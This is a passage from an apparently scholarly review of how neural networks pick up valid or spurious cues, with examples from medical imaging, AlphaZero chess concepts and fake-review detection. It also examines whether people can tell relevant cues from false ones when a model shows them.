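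*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar sources. It defines a confounding feature as one "that a person would clearly rule out", which is close to the human-competence criterion. A person would easily rule out the markers, but would less clearly rule out a patient's position. Hospital staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed, so a doctor might well say that position has some bearing on how ill the patient is.

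Careful data collection can prevent some of these problems. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

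### Beer and refried beans

Pneumonia and COVID-19 change the lungs, so a network could detect them from real signs of disease. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose a task with no apparent medical basis, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people ate refried beans or drank beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

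The same group had already found a likely explanation. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinic had taken an X-ray, and the clinics' patients differed in background and in how their knees fared. If people at one clinic drink more beer, recognising the clinic helps to predict who drinks beer. Hill and colleagues tried to remove the differences between clinics and between makers of X-ray machines, but the networks then relied on other patterns. Hill told Dartmouth Health, in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, that a network prevented from learning one pattern will learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

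Nobody traced every pattern behind the two scores, so the verdict rests partly on how absurd the predictions are. Some of the information may have been in the knees themselves. Men tend to have larger bones than women and to drink more beer, so a network that recognised a patient's sex from the knee could predict beer drinking better than chance. That would not show that drinking beer changes the knee.

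Absurd results are also easier to recognize as spurious, but most research produces plausible ones. If the networks had predicted which patients would later need surgery, an AUC of 0.73 from the same patterns could have passed for a discovery. Health Imaging quotes Hill and colleagues as writing that discovery with such a network "demands far greater proof than simply showing a model found correlations".

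### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more difficult case. The researchers treated race as a social category, not a biological one, and trained networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could do this. The networks recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and of at least 0.96 when the training and test X-rays came from different collections. Networks also did well on CT scans and on X-rays of the hand and neck.

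Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations. For most of them, they measured how well the suspected factor alone predicted race. To test bone density, they removed the brightest parts of the X-ray, where bone appears.

| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from this alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from this alone | 0.54 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 at best |
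| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predict race from all of these | 0.65 at best |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest areas, then use the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the networks' success. However, when the researchers trained a network on patients whose diseases were equally distributed across racial groups, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease might therefore matter more than the table suggests, or the balanced set may have been too small to learn from. A network still reached about 0.94 on patients whose X-rays showed no disease, which is evidence against the first explanation.

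The researchers then degraded the images. One filter blurred out fine detail, while another removed broad shapes and left only fine texture. After the second filter, the network still did well on images that the radiologists among the researchers could no longer recognise as X-rays. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and the network still predicted better than chance from an image of only 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, a ninth of the picture was almost as informative as the whole. The cue was therefore spread across the image and across levels of detail, so nobody could point to it or cut it out.

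Researchers later examined whether AI could identify race from chest X-rays because of how hospitals take and process the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded all shapes and kept only the percentage of pixels with each shade of grey. These percentages alone predicted race with an AUC of up to 0.77. A different exposure or scanner could change these percentages. But when the researchers used X-rays from one model of scanner, with the voltage fixed and the exposure within a narrow range, networks given the whole image still reached an AUC of 0.99.

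Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affect predictions of race, partly because the original hospital data contain differences between groups. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes the predictions largely to causes outside the body, based on descriptions of how X-rays that a classifier confidently called White differed from those it confidently called Asian. Such descriptions can reveal suspicious differences, but they do not measure how much each one contributes or explain why the network in Burns and colleagues' experiment did so well with the settings controlled. Acquisition settings explain some of the ability to predict race from X-rays, but what explains the rest is still unknown.

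Other kinds of image give different results. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. At a second hospital, the AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71. They then varied how strongly race and sex were correlated in the training data. When each racial group had the same proportion of men, the network could barely tell White patients from others. As the proportion of men rose among White patients and fell among the others, the AUC rose towards 0.85, about the same as for recognising sex. A network can thus appear to recognise race when it recognises something else that differs between the groups. Duffy and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to X-rays.

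### When a network can use a cue but may not

A network trained to find disease may not use race, even if it could be trained to recognise it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose chest diseases, froze it, and tried to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUC was 0.639, far below what a network trained to recognise race can reach. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks held about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that training on diagnoses had added little.

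At another hospital, cropping each X-ray to the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696. At the original hospital, neither method had much effect on how well race could be predicted.

Some evidence suggests that models do use race or something close to it. MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that predicted patients' demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than radiologists' gaps.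 A racial shortcut could explain both findings, but so could other differences between the groups. Sutariya and Petersen note that, in one reanalysis, such gaps tended to disappear after researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a gap between groups can mean. A model may be worse at distinguishing sick from healthy patients in one group, or it may distinguish them equally well in both but give one group higher scores overall. Suppose a model flags every patient who scores at least 50. In one group, the healthy patients score 20, 30 and 40 and the sick ones 60 and 70. In another group, every score is 15 points higher. The model scores every sick patient above every healthy one in both groups, but in the second group a healthy patient scores 55 and gets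 a false alarm.

Lotfinia and colleagues found the second pattern when they compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a significant difference in AUC between groups. But in one hospital, 107 of the models had false alarm rates that differed significantly between groups, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. In the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases.

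The pattern appeared even with an untrained image encoder. A network can therefore treat racial groups differently without learning to recognise race. A hospital may be able to correct the difference by adjusting the threshold for each group, without knowing which cue causes it, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

### Real cues and permissible cues

The cue to race in chest X-rays is real in the sense that it predicts patients' self-reported race, even at hospitals whose images were not used to train the network. Greater accuracy does not settle whether a diagnostic model should use it. For example, if a disease has been recorded in 20% of one group and 10% of another, a model that recognises the groups will give a patient from the first group a higher score than a patient from the second whose X-ray shows the same ambiguous shadow. On average, this may reduce the model's errors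 on the hospital's records. But if doctors had missed the disease more often in the second group, the model would repeat their mistake and make it look like medical evidence.

The same cue may be acceptable for another purpose. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical image collections include patients' self-reported race, so that researchers can check whether a model works equally well for patients of different races.

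A cue can also be unsuitable for reasons other than fairness. Zech and colleagues discuss the chest tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The tubes often appear in X-rays with that diagnosis, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Doctors would agree that the tube is relevant, and the link should hold in most hospitals. But doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis that the network is supposed to help with, so the network could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department.

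This is a problem for both the human-competence criterion and tests at other hospitals. A judge who sees only the highlighted tube may approve it, and the model may stay accurate wherever researchers test it on patients who have already been treated. The judge would also need to know when in a patient's care the hospital plans to use the model.

*RoentMod* found a related weakness by digitally adding the signs of one disease to healthy chest X-rays. Existing models then gave higher scores for other diseases too. Some diseases occur together, so the link may be true of patients in general. But a pneumonia score is less useful to a doctor if it also rises when the X-ray shows an enlarged heart.

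### Hearts and eyes

Duffy and colleagues' heart videos also yielded a finding that held up. Their networks recognised a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.85 at the second hospital, and estimated age to within about nine years on average. Cardiologists do not normally use ultrasound for either purpose, but they know that hearts change with age and differ between men and women. Changing the racial mix of the training data barely affected the predictions of age and sex. The main remaining doubt is that both hospitals mostly used the same model of ultrasound machine.

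In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from more than 280,000 patients. The network recognised patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors knew of no way to do this. The score showed that the photographs contained information about sex, but not what that information was.

Parsa Delavari and colleagues took up that question in 2023. They trained their own network to recognise sex and used methods that highlight the parts of an image that influence its prediction. From the highlighted images, they formed 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. They then measured the differences directly in a separate set of photographs, and 9 of the 14 hypotheses held. When they tested those 9 in another new set, 5 held. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches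 and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic nerve was also darker.

If none of the 14 differences were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, on average 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 would pass the first round and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 would pass both. Five passed both. They are not independent discoveries, since longer vessels usually have more branches, but chance is still a poor explanation for them.

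The measurements do not depend on the network, so the vessels would still differ even if the highlighted regions had misrepresented how it worked. Oh and Jin require this kind of outside support before a description of a model counts as even a candidate hypothesis about the world. Delavari and colleagues did not establish how much of the network's accuracy comes from the five differences, so the network may also use others, including some that are artifacts of the photographs.

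### Pain that the standard grade misses

Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for known kinds of damage in an X-ray. Black patients often report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so the extra pain might have causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict the patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43%. They concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grade misses.

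The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same study that Hill and colleagues used to predict beer drinking, so the network may have recognised the clinic or the patient's race. A network that recognised race could predict more pain for Black patients and so account for part of the racial gap, even if it had found no source of pain in the knee. The 43% figure alone cannot rule this out. Testing whether the score predicts pain among patients of the same race at the same clinic would be more informative.

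Testing on new patients from elsewhere would also help. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of a related task, found that only nine studies (27%) had tested their models on independent data. Five others had set aside one of the Initiative's own clinics for testing, but the clinics share imaging rules and quality checks. When researchers did test models on independent data, the models consistently scored lower.

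Pierson and colleagues' conclusion is still far more plausible than a link between knees and eating beans, because knee problems can cause pain and the standard grade does not cover everything that can go wrong in a knee. But radiologists cannot learn from the score what to look for, so nobody can yet measure the missing feature directly, the way Delavari and colleagues measured blood vessels.

### A biomarker from inside a model

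Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported that they had used this approach to find a new kind of biomarker, or measurable sign, for Alzheimer's disease. Prima Mente had trained a model on DNA fragments that circulate in the blood. The companies found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments to recognise patients with Alzheimer's. They then built a simpler classifier from the lengths, and it still worked when they tested it on a separate group of patients.

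This resembles the retinal study because anyone with a blood sample can measure fragment lengths without the original model. The test on separate patients makes an accident of one collection less likely, but it does not show that the disease causes the difference. Fragment lengths can also change if a blood sample waits too long before processing, so a difference in how clinics handle samples could be mistaken for a sign of disease, much as X-ray markers were mistaken for signs of COVID-19. Ruling that out would require collecting and storing samples from patients and healthy people in the same way. Using the biomarker for early diagnosis would also require following people without symptoms to see who develops the disease.

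### What separated the survivors from the failures

Accuracy did not distinguish valid discoveries from spurious correlations. The pneumonia network scored 0.931, higher than the 0.85 for recognising sex from the heart, and the networks that recognised race scored higher than either. Whether specialists had noticed the cue did not distinguish them either, since specialists had overlooked both the reversed emergency X-rays and the differences between male and female retinas.

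Testing at a new hospital was more informative and exposed many of the flaws in the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks. But a cue that depends on common medical practice, such as a chest tube, can still work at a new hospital. Experiments that changed one suspected cause at a time were better at separating valid discoveries from spurious correlations. Changing how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals greatly changed the networks' scores, while changing the racial mix hardly affected the recognition of age and sex from the heart.

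The differences between male and female retinas held up best. In that case, unlike in the failures, researchers had also turned the network's success into hypotheses about the body that measurements could disprove. Nine of Delavari and colleagues' 14 hypotheses did fail at one stage or the other, although the network that inspired them was good at its task.

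## Can people recognise a valid cue once it is shown to them?

Delavari and colleagues tested 14 hypotheses about the retina that people had formed by looking at what a network highlighted. Nine failed when the researchers measured real eyes. This is a warning for the human-competence criterion, because a person's later judgment that a cue is relevant is informative only if people usually accept valid cues and reject invalid ones. Someone who accepts every cue will never miss a valid one, but their approval doesn't help distinguish valid cues from invalid ones.

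Two other properties of a cue are easy to mistake for validity:

- A cue is plausible to people if they can see why it might bear on the answer.
- A cue is usable if knowing about it helps people get more answers right.

Some of Liu and He's participants thought that pictures with people in them came from one particular collection. This was plausible to them but neither usable nor valid. The source tag on the horse photographs was usable, since anyone who knew about it could have picked out a fifth of the horse pictures without looking for a horse. But the tag had nothing to do with horses. The interaction between ceftriaxone and lansoprazole is probably valid, but a doctor would not have found it plausible from the names of the two drugs.

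### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that even the best players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

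AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For every position, its network produces a long list of internal numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, and measured how strongly the concept is present in a position by multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results (*v* · *z*). They then compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred (*z*⁺) with a worse one that it had also explored (*z*⁻), and looked for the simplest concept that was at least as strong in the preferred one at every step *t*:

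minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

This produced far too many concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. This version seldom chose the same moves as the later one in the relevant positions. It trained on some of these positions and then had to find the right move in others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, the researchers then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of those left.

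All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
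| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because with 8 rises and 2 falls, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. Chance alone would still rarely produce such a large gain, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

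It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The researchers checked for this with a machine pupil by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

One puzzle shows how unfamiliar these ideas can be. A grandmaster chose the natural move, which develops a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, Black drives it away with a pawn, and the bishop then retreats to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster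 who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

The experiment measured whether people could use a cue. Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or description of any concept, and Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "clever" and others "not natural". Apparently, a person can learn to use a cue without being able to state it or finding it natural. The human-competence criterion does not specify whether this kind of learning is enough.

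The experiment also did not test whether the grandmasters could reject a bad idea. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero's moves are generally excellent, but a grandmaster who had learned to imitate a harmless quirk of the program would have scored as well as one who had learned a valid idea.

### Why is "Chicago" a sign of a fake review?

Chess players can check a surprising move by working out what happens next, but readers of hotel reviews have no such check. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) collected 400 real five-star reviews of Chicago hotels and paid 400 people to write fake ones. A classifier based mainly on words and short phrases detected the fakes with nearly 90% accuracy.

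Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the first did clearly better than guessing. They agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. All three were too trusting, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, although half were. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) similarly reports that people were right about negative hotel reviews 61% of the time.

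Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the classifier's cues. They distinguish tasks such as recognising objects, where people set the standard and the model imitates them, from tasks such as detecting fake reviews, where the labels come from events in the world and the model may find patterns that people do not know. It is therefore difficult to test a cue's relevance by asking people, because new cues are most likely to turn up in tasks that people do badly.

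The word "Chicago" was one of the strongest signs of a fake review, probably because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Real reviews also contain more detail about space, such as the size of the bathroom, and fake ones more often mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. These cues seem quite sensible once explained, but the explanation matters. Researchers observed 16 engineering students, 12 of whom had studied example reviews with the important words highlighted. All 12 were confused about why those words mattered, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember.

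Some of these reasons were good. One student noticed that a fake review contained nothing specific, which was close to the researchers' own explanation. Another decided that nobody would take the time to write more than about five lines. Though plausible, this reason could hardly have helped with the positive reviews, because Ott and colleagues had chosen real ones that matched the fake ones in length.

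Lai and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with 480 people recruited online. Everyone judged 20 reviews that the classifier had not trained on. In the first experiment, five groups of 80 each received a different tutorial, and a sixth group received none. The tutorials raised accuracy to only about 60%, while the classifier reached 86.3%. No tutorial was significantly better than another.

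Of the 400 people who had received a tutorial, 73.8% called it useful. The share was highest, about 90%, for a tutorial that combined written guidelines with examples, but the people who received it did not do significantly better than those with no training. People's feeling that they have understood a cue is therefore a poor guide to whether they can use it.

In the second experiment, people also saw highlights on the reviews they were judging. Highlighting the important words in a single colour did not significantly help. Accuracy rose to about 70% when words linked to fake reviews were red and words linked to real ones were green. But a person who sees mostly red can answer "fake" without finding any of the words relevant, so the gain shows that people could use the colours but is weak evidence that they accepted the cues.

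In the third experiment, people did better with highlights from the simple classifier than with highlights from BERT, although BERT was more accurate, at 90.9%. There is more reason to want cues from a better model, but they may also be harder for people to use.

None of this shows that "Chicago" is a valid cue. The test reviews came from the same 20 hotels as the training reviews. Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" would be a specific comparison, and so perhaps a sign of a real guest. To make that correction, a person would have to understand the reason behind the cue, not just memorise the word. The experiments did not test whether people could do this, because every review was of a Chicago hotel.

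### Experience changes what people notice

A short tutorial may help less than experience. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to say whether a person or a language model had written each of 300 English articles. People who rarely used such models did about as well as guessing. Among five people who often used them for writing, the majority vote was wrong on only one article. These five mentioned words that chatbots overuse, but also less obvious qualities, such as how formal or original the writing was.

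The frequent users had chosen to use chatbots and may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that practice gave them the skill. But it shows that one reader can miss a cue that is obvious to another who knows the language equally well. Ray Choudhury and colleagues similarly describe understanding in general as connecting something new to ideas one already has, so that a person without the right ideas will fail to understand. The same presumably applies to judging relevance. A panel of competent English speakers might reject a valid cue to machine-written text that a panel of frequent chatbot users would recognise at once.

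### What a face tells a judge

Researchers can ask people to name a cue and then test what they name, instead of asking them to approve one. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with American judges' decisions about which defendants to jail before trial. An algorithm given only the defendant's mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. The judges were apparently responding to something in the face, but the algorithm did not show what.

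The researchers used a second network to generate artificial faces that differed in the algorithm's predicted likelihood of jail, and asked people to describe the differences. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of the participants mentioned how well groomed the faces looked. The faces also differed in how heavy they were. Both features were related to the judges' real decisions, even after the researchers accounted for demographic characteristics and for facial features already known from psychology. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither ordinary people nor experts had known about either feature beforehand, even tacitly.

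That last check matters because a feature like grooming seems obvious once someone has named it. The participants' descriptions were also only hypotheses, which could have failed when the researchers compared them with real decisions.

Grooming helps predict what a judge will decide, so a lawyer could reasonably advise a client to comb his hair. That does not mean well-groomed defendants are less likely to flee or commit crimes. A person asked whether grooming is "relevant" might think the question is about the judge's decision or about the defendant's behaviour, and the right answer may differ between the two.

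### Guessing what a machine sees

Image networks sometimes give confident labels to pictures that look like meaningless patterns. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could identify those labels. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between the network's label and a random label for each of 48 such pictures. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Some pictures had visible features that suggested the label. The one the network called a baseball, for example, had red lines like a baseball's stitching.

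In later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was often close to 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that this says little about how often people and networks agreed. When people chose from 48 labels, agreeing on just 2 of the 48 pictures was enough to count as better than chance. The average rates of agreement were more modest:

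| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| One of eight pictures resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough similarities such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. For example, one picture that the network labelled a volcano showed a bright orange curve. Many of the 48 labels would fit that picture poorly, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have a bright orange curve. When the researchers showed people ten pictures, each with four labels that all roughly fitted it, agreement with the network averaged 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another group, given randomly chosen alternatives for the same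 pictures, agreed with the network 49.8% of the time.

Whether a label seemed right therefore depended heavily on what people could compare it with. Under the human-competence criterion, judges normally see a single cue and no alternatives, so they can easily find some resemblance or reason and stop looking.

Success in these experiments also differs from recognising a valid cue. The networks mistook the orange curve for a volcano and the red lines for a baseball, so people who could see why a network gave such an answer had found the reason for a mistake. This ability could help a researcher debug a network, but seeing why a network used a cue is not enough to make the cue acceptable.

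In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied image changes that people would normally dismiss as noise. They made two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one version made neural networks more likely to answer "elephant" and the other "clock", although the photograph showed neither. The maximum change to any colour value ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 255. People could look at both versions for as long as they liked before choosing the one that looked more like an elephant.

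In three experiments of this kind, each with almost 400 people, participants picked the version the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. The 95% confidence intervals for this bias were 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Larger alterations had a larger effect. One experiment compared an alteration with its mirror image, which has the same overall strength but no longer fits the photograph, so the effect cannot be due only to one version looking noisier.

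Some patterns that networks use can therefore influence people who do not notice them. The effect is small, and it appeared when people could not choose between the two pictures from their visible content. Veerabadran and colleagues did not show people the patterns and ask whether they were relevant, and those who were swayed might well have said no. The pattern also indicated an elephant that was not in the picture, so being swayed by it is not evidence that people recognised a valid cue.

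### Can people spot a planted false cue?

To test whether people reject invalid cues, researchers need cues they know are invalid. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three such cues in training pictures: a hospital-style tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They then added a cue to pictures that a model had assigned to other categories. They counted the model as defective if it switched to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if it switched less than 10% of the time.

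They then asked 200 people to assess models that recognised dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned about possible false cues and the rest were not. Participants saw a model's answers, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- a map of the pixels that most affected the answer;
- scores for how much the answer depended on concepts that someone had named in advance;
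- the training pictures that had most influenced the answer.

They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pixel map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
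| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants never clearly rejected a defective model. Pixel maps and concept scores lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so they may have made people more suspicious in general. With a warning, only participants who saw concept scores rejected the defective model.

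Concept scores have an advantage here because they can name the false cue, but only if someone has thought to test for it. Adebayo and colleagues found that when nobody had, the scores for other concepts gave no sign that anything was wrong. One false cue, a blurred background, was hard to detect even when the researchers tested for it.

Pixel maps also had the opposite weakness. When a picture contained a tag, the maps often highlighted it even for a sound model that did not use it. Even someone who correctly objected to the tag as a cue would then have reached the wrong verdict on the model, because the map was wrong about which cues the model used.

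The ratings don't show how many people noticed the false cue and accepted it. Someone who recommended a defective model may have thought the tag was a reasonable cue, overlooked it, or considered it unimportant because the answers were right. Only the first would be a failure of post-factum relevance.

People can also seem to understand a model when they are relying on their own knowledge. In 2021, Ana Valeria González, Anna Rogers and Anders Søgaard examined a common test in which people see the words that influenced a reading model and predict its answer. If the model is good, a person can do well by answering the question themselves and ignoring the highlighted words. The researchers therefore included a poor model, whose answers people could not predict in this way. This control and others like it changed which explanation methods came out best. Similarly, people judging whether an accurate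 model's cues are relevant may approve them because they would have given the same answers.

### Explaining links that do not exist

People can also find good reasons for a link that someone has invented. In 1980, the psychologists Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave participants case histories of firefighters. Some read about a successful firefighter who liked taking risks and an unsuccessful one who avoided them. Others read the reverse. The researchers asked some participants to explain the link in writing, and later told many of them that the cases were fictitious. People tended to keep believing in the link anyway, and explaining it seemed to make the belief more persistent.

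Either version is easy to explain, since brave firefighters may rescue more people and cautious ones may make fewer deadly mistakes. If a model predicted success from a liking for risk, a competent person would probably find the cue relevant whichever way the model used it. That judgment might be correct, since attitudes to risk could well matter in some way. But it would not show whether the model had the direction right or whether the link was an accident of the data.

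Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat human understanding as a psychological state that need not be connected to truth, so a person can sincerely understand why a cue matters when it does not. Their footnote adds that a pattern must be valid. If somebody has to check validity separately, the judgment of relevance contributes less than it appears to. Without that check, people can explain a pattern that isn't real, as the participants did with the invented firefighters.

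### The hindsight objection

Another problem with post-factum relevance is that the judge usually knows the cue worked. In 1977, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of scientific experiments. In one, researchers would inject a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, then see whether she behaved like a mother. One group learned the result of the first trial and estimated how likely further trials were to repeat it. Another group imagined that the first trial had given that result and made the same estimate.

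People who believed that the first result had really happened were more confident than the other group that it would happen again. Ordinary learning from evidence cannot explain this difference, because both groups based their estimates on the same result. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger online sample and found the same effect.

A judge applying the human-competence criterion may therefore find a cue relevant partly because a successful model used it. Suppose a doctor learns that an accurate network recognises men's retinas by their longer blood vessels. The doctor may think of men's larger bodies and find the cue natural. If the network had used shorter vessels instead, the doctor might have thought of some other difference between the sexes and found that cue natural too. The doctor's agreement would then add no evidence beyond the network's accuracy,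 which, as the pneumonia networks showed, is weak evidence that a cue is valid.

Hindsight can also make a real discovery look trivial. Someone who hears that well-groomed defendants are less likely to go to jail may feel that everybody already knew that. Ludwig and Mullainathan could call the feature new because they checked what people and experts knew beforehand.

The objection does not rule out every judgment made after the fact. A doctor who accepts the interaction between ceftriaxone and lansoprazole because of laboratory tests also judges it after learning about it, but for a reason that does not depend on a model's success. The tests could have turned out differently, whereas a story about brave firefighters is much harder to prove wrong because an equally good story could be told for the opposite result.

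Slovic and Fischhoff also found that hindsight bias shrank, but did not disappear, when people had to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. If a judge can explain both results equally well, the explanations are not evidence for either.

### Accepting and rejecting are rarely measured together

The experiments measured different things, and most of them tested only one half of what the criterion needs.

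| Experiment | What it measured | Were false cues involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess concepts | Whether people could use the cue in new puzzles | None planted |
| Hotel reviews | Whether people could use the cue, and whether they thought the tutorial useful | None planted |
| Machine-written articles | Whether people could find and use cues of their own | None planted |
| Judges' decisions | Whether people could name a feature, and whether it predicted real decisions | None planted |
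| Meaningless pictures | Whether people could guess the network's answer | Yes, since the answers were wrong |
| Tiny image changes | Whether the cue affected people's choices | Yes, but nobody pointed them out |
| Dog-breed models | Whether people would recommend the model | Yes, planted in the training pictures |
| Firefighters | Whether people believed in a link | Yes, all invented |

The study of judges comes closest to testing validity, because it compared the features people named with the judges' actual decisions. None of the other studies shows that its cues would keep working in new conditions. For instance, the test reviews came from the same hotels, and the chess solutions came from the same program.

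The dog-breed experiment comes closest to comparing how readily people accept valid and invalid cues, because it included both sound and defective models. But its participants rated whole models, so a low rating could have many causes. None of these experiments showed the same people both valid cues and cues known to be invalid, and asked which ones they found relevant.

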